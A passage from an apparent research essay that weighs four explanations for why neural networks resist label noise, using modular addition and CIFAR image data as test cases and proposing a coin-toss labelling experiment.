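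Tight clusters produce the same structure, with one strong direction per cluster. CIFAR-10 networks have a few large singular values, and Oymak's team found that most label information lies along the corresponding directions. Both facts therefore support this explanation at least as well as they support clusters. This explanation also overlaps with the previous one. Rahaman's team repeated their noise experiment with patterns taken from a standard kernel, and the weaker a pattern was in that kernel, the more rapidly it varied.

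However, a fixed kernel can't learn modular addition. If the kernel depends only on how many numbers two sums share, as the starting kernel of a very wide network does, its score for each answer to a new sum is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Averaged over the whole addition table, the right answer then scores the same as the average answer. The network has to learn new features, a step the rules-and-facts model leaves out.

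### Where the predictions differ

| Data | Clusters | Coherent gradients | Slow functions first | Shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole cluster has the same wrong label | Learns the wrong label there | Learns the wrong label there | Learns the wrong label there | Learns the wrong label there |
| A rule on inputs without clusters | No reason to succeed | Succeeds if gradients agree | Succeeds if the rule varies slowly | Succeeds if the rule follows strong directions |
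| Many clusters, each with a true label chosen by coin toss | Succeeds on clusters it has seen | Succeeds, large clusters first | Slow where opposite clusters are close | Needs about one strong direction per cluster |

Tests with concentrated noise cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all four would predict the drop in accuracy that Drory's team found on MNIST. When a cluster is full of identical wrong labels, its gradients agree, its label varies slowly, and it has a strong direction of its own.

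Models can learn a rule from partly wrong labels even when the inputs are not clustered, so clusters are not necessary for this kind of generalisation. This is proved for a kernel in the rules-and-facts model, and Doshi and colleagues show it experimentally for trained networks. Neither result shows that networks generalise without clusters on photographs.

The most informative test would use clusters whose true labels are assigned at random, because under the cluster explanation a network needs no pattern connecting one cluster to the next. The early-stopping theorem by Li's team is consistent with this, since its conditions don't depend on how classes are assigned to clusters. Experiments with correct labels also provide some support, because networks did well on arbitrary pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and on Carbonnelle's 30 artificial clusters.

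A direct test would assign each CIFAR-100 class one of two labels by coin toss, flip 20% of the training labels, and compare the result with that for a natural division, such as living things and objects. If early-stopped networks resisted the noise equally well in both cases, local agreement would be enough to explain the resistance. A large gap would mean that the networks also rely on patterns that span many clusters.

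### What defenders of the cluster explanation can reply

One reply is that the clusters form in learned features, which is true even of modular addition. A network that has learned the waves gives all sums with the same answer the same pattern of waves in a + b, which makes 113 perfectly tight clusters. Half of the table contains about 56 sums per answer. With 80% of labels wrong, about 11 of the 56 keep the right label and each wrong label appears 0.4 times on average, so the right label easily wins a vote among neighbours.

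However, the network has these clusters only because it has already learned to add, so they can't explain how it learned to. Any accurate classifier must eventually treat examples with the same answer alike. If clusters in any features at any time count as support for the explanation, it fits every case of successful generalisation, so it predicts nothing.

The other reply is that natural images differ from arithmetic. Liu and Lu acknowledge that their task leaves out the complex variability of natural images and language. Doshi's team found that a network trained on MNIST with some labels randomised also ignored the wrong labels under suitable weight decay, but a digit's neighbours usually share its label, so voting among neighbours could explain that result.

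This reply is the better one because it points to a difference that researchers can check without labels. Networks that have never seen a label can sort almost all of CIFAR-10's photographs by class, but this is impossible for modular addition. The inputs there are all pairs of symbols, and shuffling the symbols leaves that set unchanged, so nothing in it indicates which pairs have the same sum.
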